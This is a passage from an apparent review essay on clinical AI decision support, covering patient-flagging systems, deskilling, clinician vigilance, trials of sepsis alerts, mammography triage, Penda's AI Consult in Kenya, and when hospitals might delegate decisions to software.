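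The new model is clearly better at ranking patients, but its precision was still low, it produced many alerts, and its performance varied a good deal between hospitals. Its inputs include drugs that staff have given, so some of the improvement may come from patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. Such testing would also have exposed the first version's weaknesses much sooner.

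#### Routine review and random checks

Lowering the threshold for a flag is the simplest way to miss fewer patients, but it helps only those who scored just below it. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested a system in which eye doctors don't look at images that the AI classifies as clear. A more cautious threshold caught some of the missed cases of diabetic eye disease with little extra work. For age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, it caught few missed cases despite many more reviews. Several of the missed cases looked unusual, so the AI may have scored them well below the threshold. The researchers suggest that doctors might also review borderline negatives, but this would miss any patient with disease whom the AI scores far below the threshold.

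Routine review of every patient does not depend on the score. The British criteria for switching antibiotics already call for such reviews, and a review list should supplement them. The danger is that ward doctors will stop doing their own reviews because they assume the pharmacist would have called.

Random checks of unflagged patients are mainly useful for measuring how many suitable patients the list misses. In the example above, a suitable patient outside the top nine would wait 17 days on average for a random check, and most would have finished their antibiotics by then. But three checks a day add up to 90 in 30 days. If 30 of them find a patient who could switch, the hospital can estimate that a third of the 51 unflagged patients are suitable, give or take about ten percentage points. Using three checks a day this way means finding one fewer suitable patient per day.

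Random checks of unflagged patients work less well for rare conditions. If 90 checks find no missed sepsis, the true rate among unflagged patients could still be about 3.3%, because at that rate about one set of 90 checks in 20 would find nothing (0.967⁹⁰ ≈ 5%). In a hospital with 500 unflagged patients, that would be about 16 missed cases. For sepsis, a hospital would do better to start with the patients who turned out to have it and count how many the system had flagged in time.

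### Loss of skill

A clinician can correct the software only if she can still do the task without it. The main evidence that this ability may fade comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. The researchers followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the AI, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

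Sánchez accepts this only as an early signal, because the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could have changed over the same months. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the AI. The change may also not reflect lost skill, since experienced doctors would not normally forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI's prompts, and that habit might be easier to reverse.

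Sánchez searched for studies up to August 2026 and found no other direct evidence in any specialty on how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it. One person selected the studies, so the review may have missed some. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months and then have all of them work without it.

Even if the loss is real, hospitals may still be right to keep using the AI. In the two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 9 and 14 percentage points, which is more than the endoscopists appear to have lost. The loss would matter when the AI is unavailable or misses a growth that the endoscopist must then find alone.

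Trainees who have always had a model to suggest diagnoses may never develop the diagnostic ability that experienced doctors may lose. Liu, Han and colleagues call this "never-skilling". It is plausible, but the Polish study can't test it because all of its endoscopists were experienced.

Flagging patients for review probably preserves more skill than recommending a treatment does. A pharmacist still has to work through the criteria and decide for each patient on her list, but she no longer practises picking out the patients on a ward who need her. She would need that skill if the software failed, and regular random checks would help her keep it.

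### The limits of vigilance

Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. Adler-Milstein and colleagues argued in 2024 that this vigilance is a weak safeguard. One reason to agree is that people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people reading medical images miss a larger share of cases as a disease becomes rarer. If the same is true of software errors, clinicians will notice a smaller share of them as the software improves.

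Checking also becomes less worthwhile as the system gets more accurate. Suppose a doctor receives 20 recommendations a day and spends an extra minute checking each. If 1% are wrong, she encounters one error a week, after 100 minutes of checking. If 0.1% are wrong, she encounters one every ten weeks, after nearly 17 hours of checking. Understandably, few busy doctors would keep that up.

Clinicians in the sepsis and antibiotic experiments handled wrong advice fairly well. But the experiments were short, participants knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and the advice in the sepsis cases was wrong much of the time. The results therefore provide little evidence about how clinicians respond to recommendations after seeing hundreds from software that is nearly always right.

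Another reply is that hospitals can support vigilance, as the trial with traffic lights did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed fewer rare targets when they were more motivated or received false feedback about their error rates. Hospitals shouldn't give their staff false feedback, but they could tell clinicians how often they miss something, which most never learn.

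A more basic reply is that watching for errors isn't the main part of a well-designed review. The pharmacist who asks a nurse to take off a dressing is getting information the software never had, and she would need it even if every calculation were correct. She also has to say no fairly often. The Welsh team rejected about one in four flagged patients on its switching rounds, and a reviewer who does that is unlikely to start approving everything. The argument about vigilance applies much more strongly to a doctor who approves drafted orders with one click each, when nearly all of them are correct.

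This reply fails if the reviews become perfunctory, or if the list becomes so accurate that the pharmacist almost never has a reason to say no. A hospital could test for this by occasionally adding a patient whom a specialist has already judged unsuitable, without telling the pharmacist which one. Each test would add one review, and somebody would have to be ready to stop the switch if the pharmacist approved it, but the hospital would then know how often its pharmacists catch an unsuitable patient.

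## Does flagging patients for review improve their care?

Only studies of systems in live use can show whether flags help patients, because the effect depends on what busy staff do with them. These studies can measure a process (such as how soon a patient gets antibiotics), how often clinicians make mistakes, or patients' health. Effects on health matter most but are the hardest to measure, because most patients do well with or without a flag. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, only three of which evaluated what happened in practice and not just the accuracy of the predictions.

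### Switching antibiotics

A 455-bed Dutch hospital tested a program that used fixed rules to flag patients who might be able to switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Every morning, the program identified patients who had been on an intravenous antibiotic for two to three days. It excluded those whose C-reactive protein was rising, whose white cell count was very low, who were taking nothing by mouth, or whose drug or dose suggested a severe infection such as meningitis. For the remaining patients, it printed a notice that the ward secretary handed to the doctor on the ward round. The doctor decided whether to switch the patient and noted the reasons on a form.

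In *An electronic trigger tool to optimise intravenous to oral antibiotic switch*, Berrevoets, Pot and colleagues (2017) compared the internal medicine wards, which received the tool's notices, with the rest of the hospital over 26 months. Before the notices began, about half of the intravenous prescriptions in each group lasted longer than 72 hours. That share then fell by 19 percentage points on the internal medicine wards and by 6 points elsewhere, so the programme probably accounts for about 13 points. The median intravenous course on the internal medicine wards also fell from 4.0 days to 3.2, but the difference from the other wards on this measure could be chance. Both measures are process outcomes, which describe prescribing rather than patients' health.

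An infection specialist checked the flags from the first four months. Of the 194 prescriptions he could assess, 116 were suitable for a switch, a precision of 60%. Doctors switched 84 of these and continued the other 32 by drip without good reason. They made no inappropriate switches, so fairly crude rules were safe as long as a doctor rejected the unsuitable 40%. The specialist was one of the researchers, and an outsider might have judged some cases differently.

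Ross and colleagues (2026) knew of no machine-learning tool for this switch that had been tested in live use. CiplaMed's *Prospective Evaluation of A Machine Learning-Based Decision Support System* summarises a talk by William Bolton at a 2025 infectious diseases conference. His team ran the model on about 500 new patients and compared its output with decisions that pharmacists had reviewed. This is a useful test of accuracy, but it can't show whether the tool changes anyone's treatment, so it doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues, despite the summary's title.

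The model's AUROC was at first lower than it had been on past records because the model had learned from doctors' prescriptions rather than from the best decisions. The team had to adjust the model. Clinicians also have to type a patient's temperature and other details into the tool, which is an app, so it can help with a patient they already have in mind but can't find one everyone has overlooked.

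### A second reader in Kenyan clinics

In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri describes treating a four-month-old boy who came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with a suggestion to check his heart, based only on his high heart rate. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

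The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Each time a clinical officer finishes part of the record, such as the notes, tests or diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to the language model GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
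|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A window, which she must acknowledge before going on |

The clinician can keep her decision even after a red alert. She also commits to that decision before seeing the software's feedback, which should reduce anchoring.

#### Fewer errors

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the clinicians. Physicians checked the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The table covers the period after the first month, and its error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

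| Kind of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The raters often disagreed about what counts as an error. For treatment errors, agreement between two raters reading the same visit was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

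A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study its users' notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. Raters could mark an error when a clinician had asked about a symptom but hadn't written it down, so some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may be better note-keeping. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

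Patients' health didn't clearly improve. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Patients' own behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who raters judged had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), presumably because they got the drugs they came for.

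#### Getting clinicians to use it

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but that didn't help much in the first month. About 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician had the tool. Penda could compare the two groups because the software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool.

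To persuade clinicians to act on the alerts, Penda then appointed an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to help the others, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. It asked those who wrote their notes after the visit to write them during it, so that alerts would appear before the patient left. Engineers had also cut the software's response time to under three seconds. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13%.

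#### A trial of patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at 16 Penda clinics, with patients' health as the main outcome. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers and counted treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that did not clear up, within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

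NPR reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. Adjusting for differences between clinics can reverse the direction because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across them. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. If treatment failures were more common there, the AI group would look worse even if the tool helped at every clinic. The adjustment is reasonable, but an effect that appears only after adjustment is less convincing than one also visible in the raw figures. The researchers estimate that the tool might prevent as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more.

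Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the result for treatment plans was similar. But the two groups did not clearly differ on several specific tasks, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure.

The two studies suggest why better decisions may not measurably improve patients' health. Raters found treatment errors in about half of the visits in the earlier study, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most errors in these clinics must therefore do no visible harm within two weeks, so preventing one in eight of them can't change the failure rate much. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

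Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. A panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28%. Automation bias is evidently not the main problem here. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool. The trial also began four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in its control group had probably used AI Consult before and may have remembered what it taught them.

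### Sepsis and other emergencies

Effects on health should be easier to detect in sepsis, because far more patients die of it. The best-known evidence comes from TREWS, an alert system from Johns Hopkins University. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill they were, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a 3.3 percentage point lower risk of dying in hospital than patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies a risk of roughly 14% instead of 18%.

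All these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt and slow responses, not patients with and without the system. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the sepsis is obvious or the ward has enough staff, and either could affect survival. The finding gives hospitals a good reason to track how fast staff respond. HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* reports that dozens of hospitals now use TREWS, but the finding doesn't fully support the claim in its title.

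Randomised trials have found more modest benefits. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two in emergency departments. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. The median wait fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, perhaps because the hospital was already fast. The other trial, with 598 patients, combined a flag in the record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also did better, spending a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care, though the trial covered only one hospital.

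#### A large trial with an ambiguous result

Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested a sepsis alert at five Saudi hospitals. The software raised an alert if a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. The researchers first hid the alerts on every ward, then made them visible on a few more wards every two or three months, in random order, until all the wards had them. Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients.

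| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Relative risk 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest or similar | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds ratio 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds ratio 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds ratio 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
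| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | Odds ratio 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

The raw death rates were nearly the same with and without visible alerts, but the adjusted risk of death was 15% lower with them. Because of the trial's design, more of the patients with visible alerts came from the later months, which fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 12% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others. The alerts would therefore plausibly have had to save some lives just to keep the death rate level. But the size of the benefit depends on a statistical model correctly adjusting for the pandemic, and the trial can't show whether it did.

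Nurses and physicians each acknowledged nearly three quarters of the alerts. With alerts shown, 14% of flagged patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 7% when the alerts were hidden. More flagged patients also received new antibiotics (81% compared with 72%). This could explain the additional *C. difficile* infections, so false alarms can harm patients as well as waste clinicians' time.

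ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* describes a regional evaluation in London that found a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients flagged by a sepsis alert. This is consistent with the Saudi trial, but the London evaluation compared patients without randomising them.

#### Flags for other patients at risk

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) provides stronger evidence that a flag can save lives. In this trial, software read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 hospital patients and, in the alert group, warned physicians about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The software drew attention to patients whose danger was not obvious but didn't recommend a treatment, so physicians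 decided what to do. The upper end of the interval is very close to 1, which would mean no difference between the groups, so a second trial would be valuable.

Hospitals can also send the flag directly to the rapid response team, bypassing ward staff. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study in which a high deterioration score automatically alerted the team. With automatic alerts, hospital mortality was lower and the team went out more often. The software only calls the team to the bedside, and the team still decides on treatment. The call goes out even when a worried nurse would hesitate to make it, but because the study found only an association, it can't show how many lives the software saved.

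### Mammography

Flags can also determine how many people look at a case. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, an AI system gave each mammogram in one group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

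Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The final results, published in 2026, therefore concern interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and tend to be more dangerous. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

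These results are mostly error rates, and it will take years to find out whether fewer women die. But the trial is the best evidence so far that software can redirect clinicians' attention without making them miss more patients. One reason may be that a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the result doesn't apply to a ranked list where nobody reviews the patients at the bottom.

### Before the consultation

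A chatbot can ask patients for information that their records lack. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested one called PreA at two busy hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. Each patient talked to PreA on a phone for about three and a half minutes. PreA then produced a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds.

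The researchers randomised 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes after patients used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes without it, a reduction of 29%. Results were about the same when staff helped. On a five-point scale, patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with the chatbot and 3.44 without it, though they knew which group they were in. Specialists rated the chatbot's reports at 3.69 for their value in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial didn't measure whether the chatbot affected patients' health.

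Tao and colleagues also checked whether physicians were copying the chatbot. They trained a program to tell physicians' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on those who hadn't. If physicians had adopted the chatbot's wording or habits, the program should have found a pattern, but it did little better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments were also similar in the two groups.

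The researchers overstate this result when they call it compelling evidence that physicians didn't simply adopt the chatbot's output. Physicians saw the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't paste it into their notes, and they might behave differently if it appeared next to where they type. A physician could also accept a suggested diagnosis and write it in her own words without changing the average number of diagnoses. Of the 72 physicians who found the tool useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably had some influence.

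### How much of the benefit comes from the software?

Nearly all these programmes changed more than the software. The Dutch hospital gave its doctors pocket cards and held a weekly 15-minute meeting, the "Switch of the week", where a specialist discussed some of their decisions. Penda coached its clinicians, and in one of the emergency department trials the alert also brought in a pharmacist. As with the CONCERN trial, comparing such a package with ordinary care can show that the package works, but not which parts of it are responsible.

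Suppose that 40% of suitable patients switch to tablets by day three under ordinary care, 52% with weekly teaching alone, 45% with flags alone, and 62% with both. (These figures are invented.) A trial comparing the whole package with ordinary care would find a gain of 22 percentage points. A hospital that bought only the software on the strength of that trial would gain 5 points, and one that already had the teaching would gain 10 by adding the software. To measure these separate effects, researchers would have to randomise wards to all four arrangements, which is more expensive but would let hospitals see which parts to pay for.

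Penda could have separated the effect of the alerts from that of the coaching by also using the hidden alerts to coach the clinicians without the tool. Any remaining difference between the groups would then have come from seeing the alerts during the visit. Instead, only the group with the tool had both the alerts and the coaching. The improvement after the first month suggests that coaching mattered a great deal, although faster software and growing familiarity with the tool probably helped too.

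Comparisons between studies are weak evidence. Berrevoets and colleagues contrast their success rate of 72% with the 27% that Beeler and colleagues found for an electronic reminder. But the 72% counts only suitable patients, and Beeler and colleagues didn't report how many of their patients were unsuitable. Berrevoets and colleagues' success rate across all the flagged prescriptions they analysed was 38% (84 of 223). The remaining gap may be due to the teaching or to better rules for choosing whom to flag.

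The software still mattered, because the flags gave the teachers something specific to teach. The doctors' forms supplied the cases for the weekly meeting, and Penda could coach individual clinicians only because it had a record of which alerts they had left unresolved. General advice to switch antibiotics sooner would probably have had less effect.

### After the launch

A package that depends on people can weaken when they lose interest. On the Dutch wards, the share of long intravenous courses rose by about half a percentage point a month after the initial drop. This could easily be chance, but it would also fit with doctors slowly returning to old habits. At Penda, the clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study, while most of their colleagues improved.

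Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to keep monitoring the software after launch, and Penda's safety reports show what that person can find. Staff filed 12 reports of harm or possible harm during the study, and reviewers compared each with the software's log. Two patients had died, and in both cases the software had produced red alerts about the problem. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without the tool and did not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool, but the case occurred in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. A technical check of the model would have found nothing wrong in the infant's case, because the model had given the right warning.

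The software also changes. AI Consult was designed so that Penda can swap in a different language model, and newer models are much better than the GPT-4o used in the trials, so Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for one point in time. A better model may still raise more alerts, or different ones, and upset the balance that Penda spent months adjusting. Penda could check for this with little effort by running each new version silently for a few weeks, while a clinician compares its alerts with the old version's, before it interrupts anyone.

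## When is it better to let the system decide?

In nearly all the trials so far, the software advised a clinician, who made the decision. Some researchers and companies think this is often the wrong arrangement and want hospitals to let the software make some decisions.

Jia and colleagues first argue that clinicians' time is scarce and that software that only advises takes up more of it, because clinicians still have to read every case and must now check the software as well.

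Waiting for a clinician can also harm patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which largely defends the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals, says new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites estimates that 22% of adults there have no primary care provider, and that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the company running the pilot, attributes about 30% of that problem to friction in getting a prescription. Applied to the deaths, that share would be 37,500 a year, but his examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewals don't fix.

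The third reason is that a clinician can make a good answer worse. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI model alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average.

### Clinicians, AI and both together

The broadest evidence on the third reason is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding people tended to lower performance when the AI alone beat them, while adding the AI tended to help when the people alone beat it.

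Trials with physicians and language models have mostly fitted this pattern. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier ones. In the first, a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model alone did better than they did. In the second, on treatment decisions, the model helped physicians, but they did no better with it than the model did alone.

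Goh and colleagues showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort, along with an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). The physicians answered four questions and could change each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. On the most urgent question, only 12% at first gave the right answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most preferred a stress test within two or three days.

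The comparison wasn't quite fair. GPT-4 could read only text at the time, so the researchers gave it the ECG finding in words, while the physicians had to spot a subtle change in the image. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the finding. But the AI gets similar help in most trials that use written cases, even when the result is labelled "AI alone". Someone has already questioned and examined the patient, decided which findings are relevant and written them up, so the AI does only the last step by itself.

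Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so they would probably do even better on written cases. They can also read images and question patients directly, which removes part of the clinician's advantage. But even a better model can't take a wound's condition into account if nobody has looked at it. And in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment, physicians who saw the AI's advice chose an optimal treatment more often than the AI did.

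Goh and colleagues also repeated the case in May 2024 and found that ChatGPT now sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. If a clinic had delegated this decision to ChatGPT, an update could have changed how the clinic treated chest pain without any clinician choosing the change.

### The proposal from York and Warwick

Jia and colleagues propose what they call autonomous decision support, in which the software decides some cases alone, the clinician decides others alone, and the clinician decides the rest with the software's help.

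A hospital and the developer would together set the rules for choosing a route. They would first ask whether the task suits delegation. Jia and colleagues think that reading images and laboratory samples is often suitable because it depends less on context, and that intensive care is less suitable. The rules would then account for the patient's history, how serious a mistake would be, the software's confidence, and the kinds of case that the software or clinicians are known to get wrong.

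Their example is COBIx, software that examines slides of tissue from the large bowel. Such samples make up about 10% of requests to pathology laboratories, and 30–40% of them are normal. COBIx classifies each as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal, and the proposed rules work as follows:

1. A pathologist takes any slide that is out of focus or contains tissue COBIx can't assess. She also takes samples from patients who may have a condition it hasn't learned to recognise, such as a complication of a transplant.
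2. If COBIx is confident that a sample is abnormal, a pathologist reviews it with the software's help, and the most urgent samples come first.
3. If COBIx isn't confident, a pathologist reviews the sample and can ask for the software's prediction.
4. If COBIx is confident that a sample is normal, it issues the report alone, but only if the doctor who took the sample also saw nothing abnormal in the bowel.

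The last condition is the best idea in the proposal. COBIx analyzes only a slide, while the doctor who did the endoscopy saw the bowel itself. The rule uses the doctor's finding to determine whether to trust the software, even though the software can't interpret that finding. This works only if the finding reaches the system in a usable form, and endoscopy reports are often free text.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that delegation would save less time than the share of delegated cases suggests, because normal samples are usually the quickest to read. In an invented example, a laboratory has 350 normal samples that take two minutes each and 650 others that take eight, for a total of 5,900 minutes. Delegating 200 of the normal samples removes 20% of the cases but only 400 minutes, or 7% of the work. Trainees would also see fewer normal samples, and might start to see disease where there is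 none.

Jia and colleagues propose a design but don't report a trial of it. Two of the eight authors co-founded a pathology software company, and another has worked for it.

### Learning which cases to pass on

The simplest way to choose cases for a clinician to review is to send the ones on which the software has low confidence. But neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers, especially in cases unlike those in their training data. The software's confidence also doesn't indicate whether the clinician would do better.

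Researchers call the alternative learning to defer. The developer collects past cases that include the software's output, a clinician's independent decision and the right answer, and uses them to estimate how often each would be wrong about a case like the new one. If both make the same kinds of mistake, the system should pass a case on when

L × P(software wrong) > L × P(clinician wrong) + c

where L is the cost of a mistake and c is the cost of the clinician's time. The table uses invented error rates, with L = £1,000 and c = £15.

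| Software's estimate of the chance of disease | Software wrong | Clinician wrong | Harm avoided by passing the case on | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1% | 2% | −£10 | Software |
| 5–50% | 22% | 12% | £100 | Clinician |
| Over 50% | 20% | 19% | £10 | Software |

In the bottom row, the software is wrong one time in five, but the clinician is hardly better, so passing the case to the clinician isn't worth £15. A rule based only on the software's confidence would probably have passed it on.

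In practice, missed cases and false alarms are rarely equally harmful. Jia and colleagues raise this objection to CoDoc, a system by Dvijotham and colleagues that leaves each case entirely to either the AI or the clinician, depending on the AI's confidence. They argue that some decisions are serious enough to need a person even when the AI is confident. A developer can partly meet the objection by giving a missed cancer more weight than a false alarm.

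Jia and colleagues also describe a system for mammograms by Leibig and colleagues. It reports the images it classifies as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to a radiologist without showing its prediction. If the radiologist misses something the system detected with high confidence, the system displays a warning. On past mammograms, this arrangement raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 compared with radiologists working unaided, and it is unusual to improve both at once.

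A system of this kind can sort cases only by the data it has. It would assign Mrs Ellis and Mr Shah, the two patients with identical vital signs, to the same decision-maker unless it also had their diagnoses. It could still learn from past decisions that clinicians do better than the software on some groups of patients, for the same reason that Alur and colleagues' test can detect useful side information. But those decisions must come from clinicians who saw the patients. If they come from clinicians who read the same images in a laboratory, the estimate of clinicians' performance will leave out the effect of whatever they learn at the bedside.

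### When review is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a rule for a whole class of decisions. A hospital should delegate when the harm that review would avoid is worth less than the review costs. Review is worthwhile if

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If review cuts the error rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, it prevents one error in every 1,000 cases. At £15 a case, reviewing 1,000 cases costs £15,000, so review saves money only when an error costs more than that.

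Whether a review is worthwhile depends partly on any harm from the delay and the value of what the clinician would otherwise have done. If a pharmacist could use the same ten minutes to find an overlooked patient, that time may be worth much more than her wages. If reviewers introduce more errors than they catch, review isn't worth having even if it takes no time or money.

The error rates are hard to compare, because a trial would need roughly 23,500 cases in each group to reliably distinguish 0.2% from 0.1%. Missing information causes a worse problem, because if experts judge the software's decisions from the same record the software used, they will miss the same facts and call its decisions correct, however large the trial is.

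To see the effect, take the same example with errors at £10,000 each, and add unrecorded facts that make the software's decision wrong for another 0.3% of patients. A clinician who only reads the record can't catch these errors. One who also talks to the patient catches two thirds of them, but her review costs £25. (These figures are invented too.)

| | No review | Reading the record (£15) | Reading the record and talking to the patient (£25) |
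|---|---|---|---|
| Errors visible in the record | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Errors from unrecorded facts | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| All errors | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Harm avoided per case | – | £10 | £30 |

A test on the record would show only the first row, so the hospital would conclude that it should delegate. But the more expensive review is worth having, because it avoids £30 of harm for £25. The cheaper review still isn't worth having. Missing information is therefore a good reason for a review that looks for it, but not for having a clinician sign off on the information the software already has.

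### Delegation in practice

#### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any change in vision, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which uses photographs of the retina to decide whether a patient should see an eye doctor. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. The FDA has since authorised similar products from other companies.

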